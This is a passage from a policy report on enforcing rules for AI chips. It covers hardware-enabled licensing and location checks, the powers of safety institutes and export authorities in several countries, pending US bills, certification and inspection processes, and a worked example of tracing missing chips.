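The objection about power would remain even if the technology worked perfectly, because whoever can refuse a licence can stop a company, a university or a country from computing, for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety. CNAS says that offline licensing need not include a power to shut chips down at will, and does not advocate one. Without that power, an owner can rely on the chip until the current licence ends, but a regulator can still stop it a few days or weeks later by refusing to renew the licence.

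Sharing the keys would prevent one party from deciding alone. Suppose nine states each hold a key and a licence needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to forge a licence. But any four states could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, since only five would be left. Requiring fewer signatures would make a blockade harder and forgery easier. The Clipper chip's keys were also divided, but both holders belonged to the same government. Sharing offers more protection when the holders have different interests and are unlikely to abuse their power together.

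Narrow rules would limit what the key holders could do even if they all agreed with one another. A guarantee processor could require a licence only for computations above a high threshold, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads". An ordinary business could then keep its chips running whatever the regulator decided.

Such a promise is hard to combine with flexibility. Petrie and Aarne would allow authorised updates to change the rules, and possibly the conditions for accepting later updates. A group able to authorise updates could start with a narrow rule and widen it. To prevent this, designers would have to fix some permissions permanently in the hardware, and nobody could then withdraw them if a permitted use later proved dangerous.

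## Who enforces chip rules now, and what safety institutes may do

No safety institute in the United States, the United Kingdom or South Korea enforces rules on AI chips. The European Union's AI Office can enforce rules on companies that develop models, but not on those that sell, own or rent out chips. In all four places, the power to stop a shipment of chips belongs to the export authorities that control trade in sensitive goods.

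| Body | Legal basis | Demand information | Enter premises | Order a halt or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: BIS | Export Control Reform Act 2018 | Yes, by subpoena if necessary | Yes; abroad, it depends on local cooperation | Can stop shipments, bar a company from exporting and impose civil fines |
| US: CAISI | No statute of its own | No | No | No |
| UK: Export Control Joint Unit and the customs service | Export Control Act 2002 and customs law | Yes, from exporters | Yes | Can revoke licences and seize goods |
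| UK: AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | No | No | No |
| EU: national export authorities | Dual-Use Regulation 2021 and national law | Yes | Depends on national law | Can refuse or revoke licences; penalties vary by country |
| EU: AI Office | AI Act | Yes, from model developers | No, but it can demand access to a model | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn; the Commission can fine |
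| South Korea: trade ministry | Foreign Trade Act | Yes | Yes | Can stop shipments and bar offenders from trading |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | Can order a company to stop a violation; can fine |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | No | No | No |

None of these laws creates a scheme for certifying AI chips as secure against tampering. The export authorities' powers mostly concern where goods go and who receives them. BIS's November rule on remote access goes further by making some licences depend on who rents the chips, but BIS still cannot order a lawful American owner to stop a training run.

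BIS, which licenses chip exports, and CAISI, which tests AI models, both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the same cabinet secretary, but they show little public sign of working together on chips. When BIS wanted a check on the performance and security of H200s bound for China, it required exporters to use an independent laboratory. CAISI appears to have published no advice on chip exports.

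### Institutes that test by agreement

The difference between an institute and a regulator matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models with their developers' permission. A developer that withheld its next model would not break any law, though it might lose goodwill, and the institute could not examine the model.

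The American arrangement is also voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework for early access to advanced models. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

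Voluntary testing has a practical advantage because developers may show their unreleased work more freely to a body that cannot punish them. But it suits chip enforcement badly, because smugglers and companies hiding training runs have no reason to sign an agreement, and they are the people an inspector most needs to reach.

CAISI is also very small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Renting about 570 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour would use all of it. The hypothetical training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost fourteen times that amount. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK institute.

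CAISI's leadership has been unstable as well. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

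In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (A bill in the House would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the old abbreviation.)

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

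Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead officials to change or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that access to the president might bring CAISI influence and money. Both could be right, but the first concern matters more for chip enforcement, because foreign governments and companies would have to trust the institute's measurements. They are less likely to do so if its staff answer to a White House that has also negotiated chip sales.

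### The EU AI Office

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises most of them through its AI Office. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026 and build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer.
2. If the information is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code.
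3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses information or access, or ignores a required measure.

A developer's technical documentation must include some information about hardware use: the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can therefore ask how a developer arrived at its compute figure. The Commission can fine a company that supplies a false figure, which a safety institute that works by agreement cannot do.

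The AI Office cannot, however, search a data centre, count its chips or seal its servers. Article 92 covers access to a model, from which evaluators may learn a good deal about the model's abilities but little about the machines that trained it. The Act applies to developers that put models on the European market, so the AI Office would have no obvious way to reach a company that trained a model in secret outside Europe and never offered it there.

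The powers are also so new that nobody yet knows how the AI Office will behave when a large developer resists.

### What Korean law gives its institute

South Korea differs from Britain and the United States because its safety institute has a basis in statute. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act says that the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate one, so even its existence is at the minister's discretion. The article lists the institute's tasks. It is to:

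- define and analyse risks to AI safety;
- research safety policy;
- research criteria and methods for evaluating safety;
- research safety technology and standards;
- cooperate with institutes abroad;
- support the work of making AI systems safe under the Act;
- carry out other safety projects that a presidential decree may add.

Nothing on the list lets the institute demand documents or give orders. Article 40 gives those powers to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint, it can require a company to submit material, and its officials can enter the company's offices to examine records. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

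This is close to a working division of labour, in which specialists study the risk and officials with legal powers act on it. Under the last task on the list, the government could add some technical work on chips by decree. Making the institute an inspector would be harder, because the power to enter premises or impose penalties would normally need an act of parliament. The ministry can impose fines, but they are so small that they are a weak deterrent.

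### What public bodies already do on hardware

The most relevant technical work in the US government is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. NIST's *Hardware Security* describes a programme on semiconductors in general. The programme produces measurements, guidance and test data, but cannot require chip companies to use them. Several of its planned projects are directly relevant to problems with hardware-enabled mechanisms.

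A chip's power use can leak its secret keys, a weakness that could break a location check or an offline licence. Engineers can currently measure this leakage accurately only after they have made the chip, by collecting millions of recordings of its power use. NIST plans tools that would estimate the leakage at each stage of design, when a company can still fix the fault cheaply.

Another project would use electron beams to image the circuits of prototype chips and test ways of stopping an attacker from extracting data. NIST also wants to improve checks on the wiring that connects chips in one package. Inspectors would need such methods to find a backdoor added at the factory. A third project would create a public collection of faulty chip designs, each with a corrected version, so that toolmakers could see which flaws their security software misses.

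NIST has already published a guide to checking that a computer's parts are genuine and unaltered. The equipment maker stores information about the parts in the device, and the buyer later compares it with the parts that are there. In 2015 NIST also described a prototype for keeping cloud workloads on trusted hardware in a known location. It was designed to help cloud customers control where their data went, not to help a regulator verify location when it suspects the data centre's owner of lying.

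NIST and Canada's cyber security centre already validate encryption modules, the hardware or software components that protect secret keys, against a standard called FIPS 140-3. Accredited private laboratories do the testing. The standard's higher levels require hardware to show evidence of tampering or to erase its keys when someone breaks in. US agencies must use validated modules when they rely on encryption to protect sensitive information. Validation covers only the module, so a validated module inside an AI chip would not prove that the rest of the chip obeyed a limit.

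#### The chip-traceability prototype

NIST is also working on traceability, which means recording where a chip and its components came from. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi) describes a workshop held in January 2026. The named speakers included people from Google, Microsoft, IBM, AMD, Intel, car makers and government departments. None were from Nvidia or TSMC, the two companies that matter most for AI chips.

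The participants agreed that traceability was too large a problem for any one company. They were willing to adopt common terms and standards, but they were reluctant to share commercially sensitive data, and few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one. They also did not agree on who should pay. Advanced packaging makes tracing harder because one finished product may contain small chips from several suppliers, each with its own history.

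One group aimed to agree within six months on the minimum information a traceability record should contain. A trial using that information would follow, with automated records as a goal for 2028 or 2029. Another group proposed regulations that would make companies in the supply chain identify themselves with standard codes. This would need a regulator, and according to the group's notes, the government must also prove it is willing to enforce or reward adoption. Lightman and colleagues planned to start work on a prototype within a couple of months and probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

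This work could supply the data format for a chip register. It would help less with finding smuggled chips, because its main aim is to show a buyer that a product is authentic. An H100 in an unlicensed data centre in Shenzhen may have a genuine history up to the point where a reseller stopped reporting.

Britain has contributed to chip enforcement mainly by funding research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which commissioned the flexHEG studies, is a funding body with no powers over chip companies. If one of its projects produced a working device, any requirement to fit it would have to come from another part of government.

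### The bill that would put CAISI in statute

The executive branch created CAISI, so a president or commerce secretary can reshape it without congressional approval. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would establish it in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have CAISI evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would submit to this testing under voluntary agreements. CAISI would also compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries, and its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

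One of CAISI's duties covers hardware. Under it, CAISI would support NIST's laboratories in developing standards and guidance on, among other things, data centre security and "hardware security mechanisms". For example, it could help write a test of how well a chip protects its signing key. Companies would decide whether to adopt the result, and CAISI would report how many did and what prevented the others from doing so.

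The bill explicitly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also bars any government body, federal or local, from regulating a developer's related activities using what the developer gives CAISI.

That clause would encourage companies to be candid, but it could hinder chip enforcement. Suppose a developer gave CAISI training records during a test, showing that it had used chips supplied without a licence. CAISI might be unable to pass the records to BIS for use against the developer, even though the two bodies are in the same department. A court might have to decide whether an export penalty counts as regulating the developer.

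The bill would provide modest funding and staff. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, although Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice-president's salary. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the funding "insufficient". He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and remove the limit on experts, then withdrew both because the right numbers were not yet clear. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that his earlier draft, written with Representative Lori Trahan, included $100 million a year for three years. That would be only slightly more than the UK institute appears to receive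 now.

CAISI's remit could still grow. The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move CAISI to another agency in the department, make it a separate agency, or ask Congress to give it more authority. The study could cover powers to oversee compute, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests exploring.

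Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, it would also write CAISI into law and expand the government's authority to hire technical experts. Its standards would be voluntary too.

### Bills that would create compulsory powers

Other proposals would let the government compel AI developers, but most give that power to someone other than CAISI.

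| Proposal | Who would gain the power | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the Commerce Secretary | Set safety rules and license independent verifiers; issue emergency orders |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | Review models before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
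| SAFE AI Act | NIST | Lead a process for testing and verifying models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Protect the public from AI risks; advanced development would pause until the agency existed |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or its internal use of one, if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore halt a training run, but would need to know that it was happening. Compute records and checks on clusters could help with that.

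The bill's June draft would have had CAISI certify the private verifiers that assess developers and receive their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the new Under Secretary license them instead. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Together with H.R. 9363, this would leave CAISI to run voluntary tests and put another office in charge of the rules.

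The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary would have to review that threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, but could only raise it. Only Congress could lower it to cover equally capable models trained with less compute.

Many duties would also depend on the developer's size. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company could complete seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at $140 million each, and still fall below the spending threshold if it spent little else on AI development.

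The American AI Security Act would go further, MeriTalk reports, by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model and information about its training before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing it. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a short-staffed agency would let models through by default.

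The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their AI systems. An operator might provide this through software or by cutting the power, without an off-switch inside the chip. The company would control the switch, and the government would order its use. This makes the measure much easier to introduce than a licence built into hardware, but it offers little protection against an owner who refuses the order.

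None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven bills from Obernolte's package had cleared the Science Committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

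Democrats will then control both chambers while President Trump remains in the White House. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The Chip Security Act has a much better chance of passing this year. It would give its new duties to the Commerce Secretary, and the June text includes no role for CAISI.

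## How an institute could enforce hardware rules

Enforcing hardware rules takes people who can judge whether a chip's signing key is safe, or whether a batch of missing replies to location checks indicates theft or a network fault. BIS has few such people. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, calls the bureau "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and doubts that it has the time, money or expertise to test on-chip security itself. A safety institute already employs technical staff, though they mostly work on AI models. The US institute is part of NIST, but the government's chip-security specialists work in other parts of the agency.

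An institute also tests what models can do, so its staff can compare the results with the compute used for each model and work out which clusters deserve attention. When better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute, the institute could advise the government to lower its compute threshold or register smaller clusters. BIS might not notice the change, because its shipment records don't cover what models can do.

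Another argument is that an institute has no exports to promote. The Commerce Department both promotes and controls American exports, and the government takes a 25% fee on H200 sales to China, so a finding that a chip is easy to smuggle could cost the government money. This argument is weak for CAISI, which belongs to the same department and may lose senior staff to the White House. It is somewhat stronger in Britain, where the institute and the export authority are in different departments, although the institute's department also promotes the technology industry. Outsiders could trust an institute's independence more if the law protected its director and its right to publish.

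### Five tasks and the powers they need

An institute could take on five enforcement tasks. The table lists them in order of the legal power they require.

| Task | Input | Output | Power needed | Who would do it otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write standards for chip security | Research on attacks, trials on chips, industry comments | A standard with test methods | None | NIST's laboratories; industry groups |
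| Test and certify mechanisms | Sample chips, design documents, laboratory reports | A certificate, or a refusal with reasons | A rule that gives the certificate legal effect | BIS, with private laboratories |
| Keep the register and analyse reports | Sales records, location replies, cluster reports | Warnings and referrals | A duty on companies to report; permission for agencies to share data | BIS |
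| Inspect sites | A warning or a random selection, and the register | An inspection report | A right of entry or the owner's agreement; abroad, the host country's consent | BIS, foreign authorities or accredited auditors |
| Order remedies and fines | The inspection report and the company's reply | An order, a fine or a referral to prosecutors | A law that creates the penalties and a right of appeal | BIS and the Justice Department |

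### Writing standards for chip security

To set a standard, the institute would first have to decide whether a mechanism must withstand a company, a criminal group or a state, and how much that attacker could spend. It would then write requirements that a laboratory can test, try them on real chips, and revise them as researchers discover new attacks.

Some relevant standards already exist. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption modules, defines four levels of security. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that includes almost every large chip and computing company, has an open-source specification called Caliptra for protecting chips at the hardware level. CNAS recommends that NIST collect such standards and look for gaps in how they apply to hardware-enabled mechanisms.

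One gap is protection against the chip's holder, which location checks and offline licences need. Burga's draft rule therefore calls for protection that is expensive to defeat, ideally at a cost that rises with the number of chips. If a chip costs $25,000 and defeating each chip's protection costs another $30,000, a smuggler pays more than double for every working chip. But if a single $1 million software attack defeats the protection on every chip of that model, a smuggler with 1,000 chips pays only $1,000 extra for each. A useful standard would set a minimum cost for both kinds of attack.

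An institute needs no new power to write a standard, so it could begin at once. H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law, includes this work among the center's duties. But a chip company could ignore the standard unless it got something in return for complying.

### Testing and certifying mechanisms

Burga proposes giving companies that comply a "High Security" certificate, which would let them export more chips. This is part of an approach he calls conditional export controls, in which BIS would place tighter limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse and looser limits on chips with built-in security.

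Burga wrote his proposal for the Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded. The rule let a company in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s worth $42.5 million. A smuggler could set up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each and buy that many chips through each one. Burga would have cut the allowance to 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, in countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. Certified chips would have kept the higher allowance. A smuggler would have needed 50 shell companies instead of six to collect 10,000 uncertified H100s in a year.

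An exporter would have had to show that a chip either resisted tampering or revealed it, and that its protection was costly to defeat. The chip would also have needed at least one of two functions:

- regular checks, for example every month, that nobody had moved it to a forbidden destination;
- a limit that made it much less useful for forbidden work, especially training powerful models.

Exporters could have applied on the basis of location checks 60 days after the rule's publication, but would have had to wait ten months to apply on the basis of built-in limits. One certificate would have covered all identical chips. Exporters would have had to report successful tampering immediately, and BIS could have withdrawn the certificate.

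BIS would have made the decisions, with technical advice from NIST and the Defense Department. Chip companies would have had to prove that their mechanisms worked and pay for the tests. Burga set goals instead of detailed specifications because officials find it hard to specify technology that does not exist yet. Without detailed specifications, however, a company cannot predict what BIS will accept, and a government eager for exports could approve a weak chip. A published test standard from the institute would reduce both problems.

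The precedent he cites is a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, which is good evidence that companies will add security in return for lighter rules. The evidence is weaker for chips that report on their users, because customers wanted encryption anyway and few want such chips.

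#### Certification under the current rules

Burga argued that his plan carried little risk because it only tightened the rules, so if someone broke a certified mechanism, the controls would be no weaker than before. This argument fits the rules of November 2026 less well. Chips for Malaysia now need a licence whatever their features, so making approval easier for certified chips would loosen controls, and a broken mechanism would then do harm. Certification would also no longer benefit exporters to some of the countries he listed as risky destinations, such as India and the Philippines, because exports there now normally need no licence.

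#### How NIST validates encryption modules

NIST and its Canadian partner already run a certification scheme that an institute could copy. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, validation works as follows:

1. A company signs a contract with an accredited private laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against published requirements.
3. The laboratory sends the results to the validation programme with a signed letter recommending approval. Some applicants also pay a fee.
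4. The programme's staff make a brief first check and return any comments. The module then waits until reviewers are free.
5. The reviewers examine the evidence and send questions to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests.
6. After a final check, the programme gives the module a certificate number and publishes the validation.

With this arrangement, an institute could certify chips without owning a large test laboratory. It would still need reviewers skilled enough to find mistakes, because each laboratory is paid by the company whose product it tests.

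Those reviewers can become a bottleneck. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules. An Amazon module spent at least 377 days in the process, about 329 of them waiting for its review to start (sec-certs, *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*). An Intel module spent at least 341 days, 250 of them waiting (sec-certs, *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*). In October 2025, Lawlor estimated in slides for the testing company Lightship Security that about 15 people were handling 236 modules, or roughly 16 each.

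NIST tried to shorten the queue in 2024 by reviewing some modules less rigorously. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains that these modules received certificates lasting two years instead of five. Lawlor says the measure did not significantly reduce waiting times. NIST is now automating parts of the process, so that laboratories can submit test evidence in a standard digital form.

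The queue shortened from 244 modules in July 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on 24 November (NIST's *Modules In Process List*). Of the 12 modules waiting for review on the November list, eight had waited less than a month and the other four, all from the SK hynix group, at least 11 months. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including preparation and laboratory work, takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. It puts the wait before review at almost two years, which no longer fits most modules on the November list, so its estimate of the total time may also be too high.

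A company selling thousands of $25,000 chips can easily afford $200,000, but an 18-month delay is serious because a faster chip may have replaced the certified one by then. Companies could shorten the delay by having laboratories test the security module before the rest of the chip is finished, then using the same module in several products. Burga also proposes fast-tracking chips with mechanisms that BIS has already approved. An institute would have far fewer products to certify than NIST, since few companies design AI chips. But each review would be harder if the mechanism had to withstand an attack by the chip's owner.

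BIS can attach conditions to licences under existing law, so certification might need only a BIS rule, not a new act of Congress. BIS should keep the power to withdraw a certificate, because an institute that had approved a chip might be slow to admit it had missed a flaw.

### Keeping the register and analysing reports

Someone has to read the reports that certified chips generate, and an institute's analysts could do this. They could match each sale with later transfers and location replies, estimate how many chips can be expected to fail to respond for innocent reasons, and investigate the exceptions. They would ask the owner for an explanation and refer unexplained cases to BIS.

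This work could overwhelm a small team. An analyst who cleared 20 cases a day could handle about 400 a month, so the 5,000 innocent failures a month in the earlier example of a million chips would require 12 or 13 analysts. Software could reduce the number of cases by grouping related failures, since one faulty network switch may cut off dozens of chips at once.

The register would also need a law that compels companies to report. The closest American design for giving a safety body that task is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from five senators led by Mitt Romney. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The senators introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

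The bill's hardware duties were compulsory but narrow:

- Owners of data centres capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to report each site's location and the owner's name.
- Sellers of controlled AI chips, and cloud providers, would have had to check foreign customers. They would have recorded who ultimately owned the customer and where it would use the product, and reported dealings that could threaten national security.
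- Sellers and cloud providers would also have had to tell the office how they carried out these checks.

The office could have fined anyone who broke these rules up to $1 million a day. But it would not have learned how many chips a data centre held or who the centre's main customers were. It could have banned the release of a dangerous model, but the bill gave it no power to enter a site or stop a training run. The bill also covered only models accessible to users in the United States, which might have excluded a model that a developer kept for its own use.

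The bill's threshold for data centres, which matched the one in the 2023 executive order, was also imprecise. It did not specify a bit length, so half as many H100s would have reached the limit if their performance was measured at 8 bits instead of 16.

Under the bill, the new office would have made and enforced the rules, and the existing safety institute at NIST could have offered advice and technical help. The office would have had $50 million, up to 50 staff hired outside normal civil service rules, and at least one employee on loan from each of eight agencies, including BIS and NIST. The bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but did not mention chip design or export enforcement.

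The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would also create a public register of large AI developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no register of chips or data centres.

An institute would need permission to see BIS's confidential licensing records, but what it shares with BIS needs limits. A workable law could let the two share chip and location records freely while barring the use of voluntary model test results in enforcement.

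### Inspecting sites

An institute could send engineers to inspect a site, either at random or because of a warning in the register. They would identify the chips, test them for tampering, compare the results with the records and write a report. A law could give them a right of entry at home. For sites abroad, BIS could make the buyer agree to inspections as a condition of the licence, but the host country would still have to let foreign officials carry them out.

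*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing inspections gradually. The largest data centres would first provide detailed but anonymous reports of how they used their chips. One way to check these reports, which Belfield cites from Yonadav Shavit, is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with undeclared training, though a faulty connection could also delay the answer. The auditor could tell that a chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Later, inspectors would visit data centres to look for tampering and compare the equipment with the reports, which would also help them decide which sites to visit first.

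#### The risk to voluntary testing

If an institute that tests models by agreement could also search a developer's data centres, the developer's lawyers might advise the company to share as little as possible. The government would gain access to the data centres but lose early knowledge of the models, and that knowledge may matter more for safety.

The danger depends on who is inspected, and most of the people who lose chips don't submit models for testing. A reseller in Thailand, for example, has no voluntary relationship with CAISI to protect. But the leading developers rent computing around the world, so inspecting a cloud company could still reveal their work. An inspection limited to serial numbers and signed chip replies would create little conflict, much less than one that examined training records.

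The National Transportation Safety Board is a model for a possible compromise. It investigates transport accidents in the United States and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine an airline, and other agencies decide what action to take. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying similar subpoena powers for an enlarged institute that it calls CAISI+, along with access to models and powers to oversee compute. It asks the White House to look for gaps in existing law and report to Congress on any new powers needed, but does not ask for immediate powers of inspection.

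#### Staff and equipment

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 is less than a third of the lowest estimated running cost.

Inspections would require more people, because the CAISI+ staffing plan covers research, security testing, policy and support but no inspectors. If a team of four needed three weeks for each site, including preparation, travel and the report, it could inspect about 16 sites in a 48-week year. Inspecting 160 sites a year would take ten teams, or 40 people, which is half of the smallest proposed technical staff.

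CAISI+ would also have a small, highly secure cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips for testing models, which could also help check training records. Re-running samples from the hypothetical 29-day training run would take 100,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 512 H100s. It would take more than a month on 128, and the model might not fit in their memory. A secure government cluster could make developers more willing to supply the code and data needed for these checks, but it would also become a target for spies.

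### Ordering remedies and fines

After an inspection, the enforcing body would send its findings to the company, consider the reply and choose a remedy. It might order a full count of the chips, suspend further shipments, impose a fine or stop the work in a data centre. The company would need a right of appeal, because a false alarm could shut down a lawful business.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are a useful template for these protections, although they concern dangerous models, not missing chips. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger existed. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

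Fines have to be large compared with the value of the computing. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day. The 2024 bill's maximum fine of $1 million a day would add about a fifth to that cost, and a rich developer might pay it. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for breaking an emergency order is $10 million per violation per day, roughly twice the daily cost of renting the chips.

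Belfield proposes that a developer that refuses oversight should not be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for the largest training runs. This penalty would work better against companies abroad because the government would not have to collect any money. However, it would work only while foreign companies need chips that the government controls, and it would not affect the chips they already have.

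#### The precedent of the Atomic Energy Commission

Having one institute both advise companies and punish them creates a conflict of interest. Its engineers might have to investigate the failure of a chip they had certified, or advise a company on security one month and build a case against it the next.

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating it. Critics accused the commission of setting weak safety rules to help the industry grow. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, researchers from the government's own nuclear laboratories questioned whether the commission's rules were adequate. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved nuclear power research and development to another agency.

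The new regulator kept technical research, inspection and enforcement together, and the 1974 law gave it its own research office. The precedent is therefore strong evidence against combining regulation with promotion, but only weak evidence against combining regulation with technical expertise. For AI chips, it is a reason not to leave every decision to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. It would also be a reason not to give those decisions to an institute, if the government expected that institute to help American AI companies win customers.

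After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, even though the roles had been separated. Nuclear plants needed a licence to operate, so their regulator did not depend on operators' goodwill, whereas CAISI depends on AI developers' consent for its main work.

### From a missed reply to a penalty

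Imagine that Congress has passed the Chip Security Act and that BIS recognises certificates from an institute. A company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, wants 4,000 certified chips for a new data centre. The work could divide as follows:

1. **Certification.** The chip's designer pays an accredited laboratory to attack some sample chips. The institute reviews the results and certifies the model.
2. **Licensing.** BIS approves the export. As a condition of the licence, the buyer agrees to monthly location checks and inspections at short notice.
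3. **Registration.** The data centre connects the chips. A landmark server in Singapore confirms that all 4,000 are nearby, and the institute records them.
4. **Missed reply.** In the seventh month, 320 chips do not answer. At a normal failure rate of 0.5%, the institute would expect about 20. The other 3,680 answered on time, so its analysts rule out a fault in the landmark server.
5. **Explanation.** The institute asks the company what happened. The company replies that 40 servers, with eight chips each, are in a storeroom awaiting repair. The institute passes the case to BIS.
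6. **Inspection.** BIS obtains the Malaysian government's agreement and sends an export control officer with one of the institute's engineers. The engineer asks staff to switch on the 40 servers and has each chip sign a random number. Fifteen servers work once technicians replace a network part. The other 25 are dummies, so 200 chips are missing.
7. **Penalty.** The institute reports the technical findings. BIS hears the company's explanation, stops further shipments and considers a fine. If the evidence suggests a deliberate crime, the Justice Department takes over.

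US export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. At $25,000 each, the missing chips cost $5 million, so the fine could reach $10 million. Collecting it would be difficult if the company had no American assets. Losing access to future chips could hurt the company more, unless its owners had planned to close it after the theft.

The 200 chips would still be missing. With monthly checks, a smuggler could have several weeks before anyone noticed, and the inspection would add to the delay. If the chips also needed an offline licence, they would stop working when it expired. Without that requirement, BIS would have to trace them through shipping records and informants.

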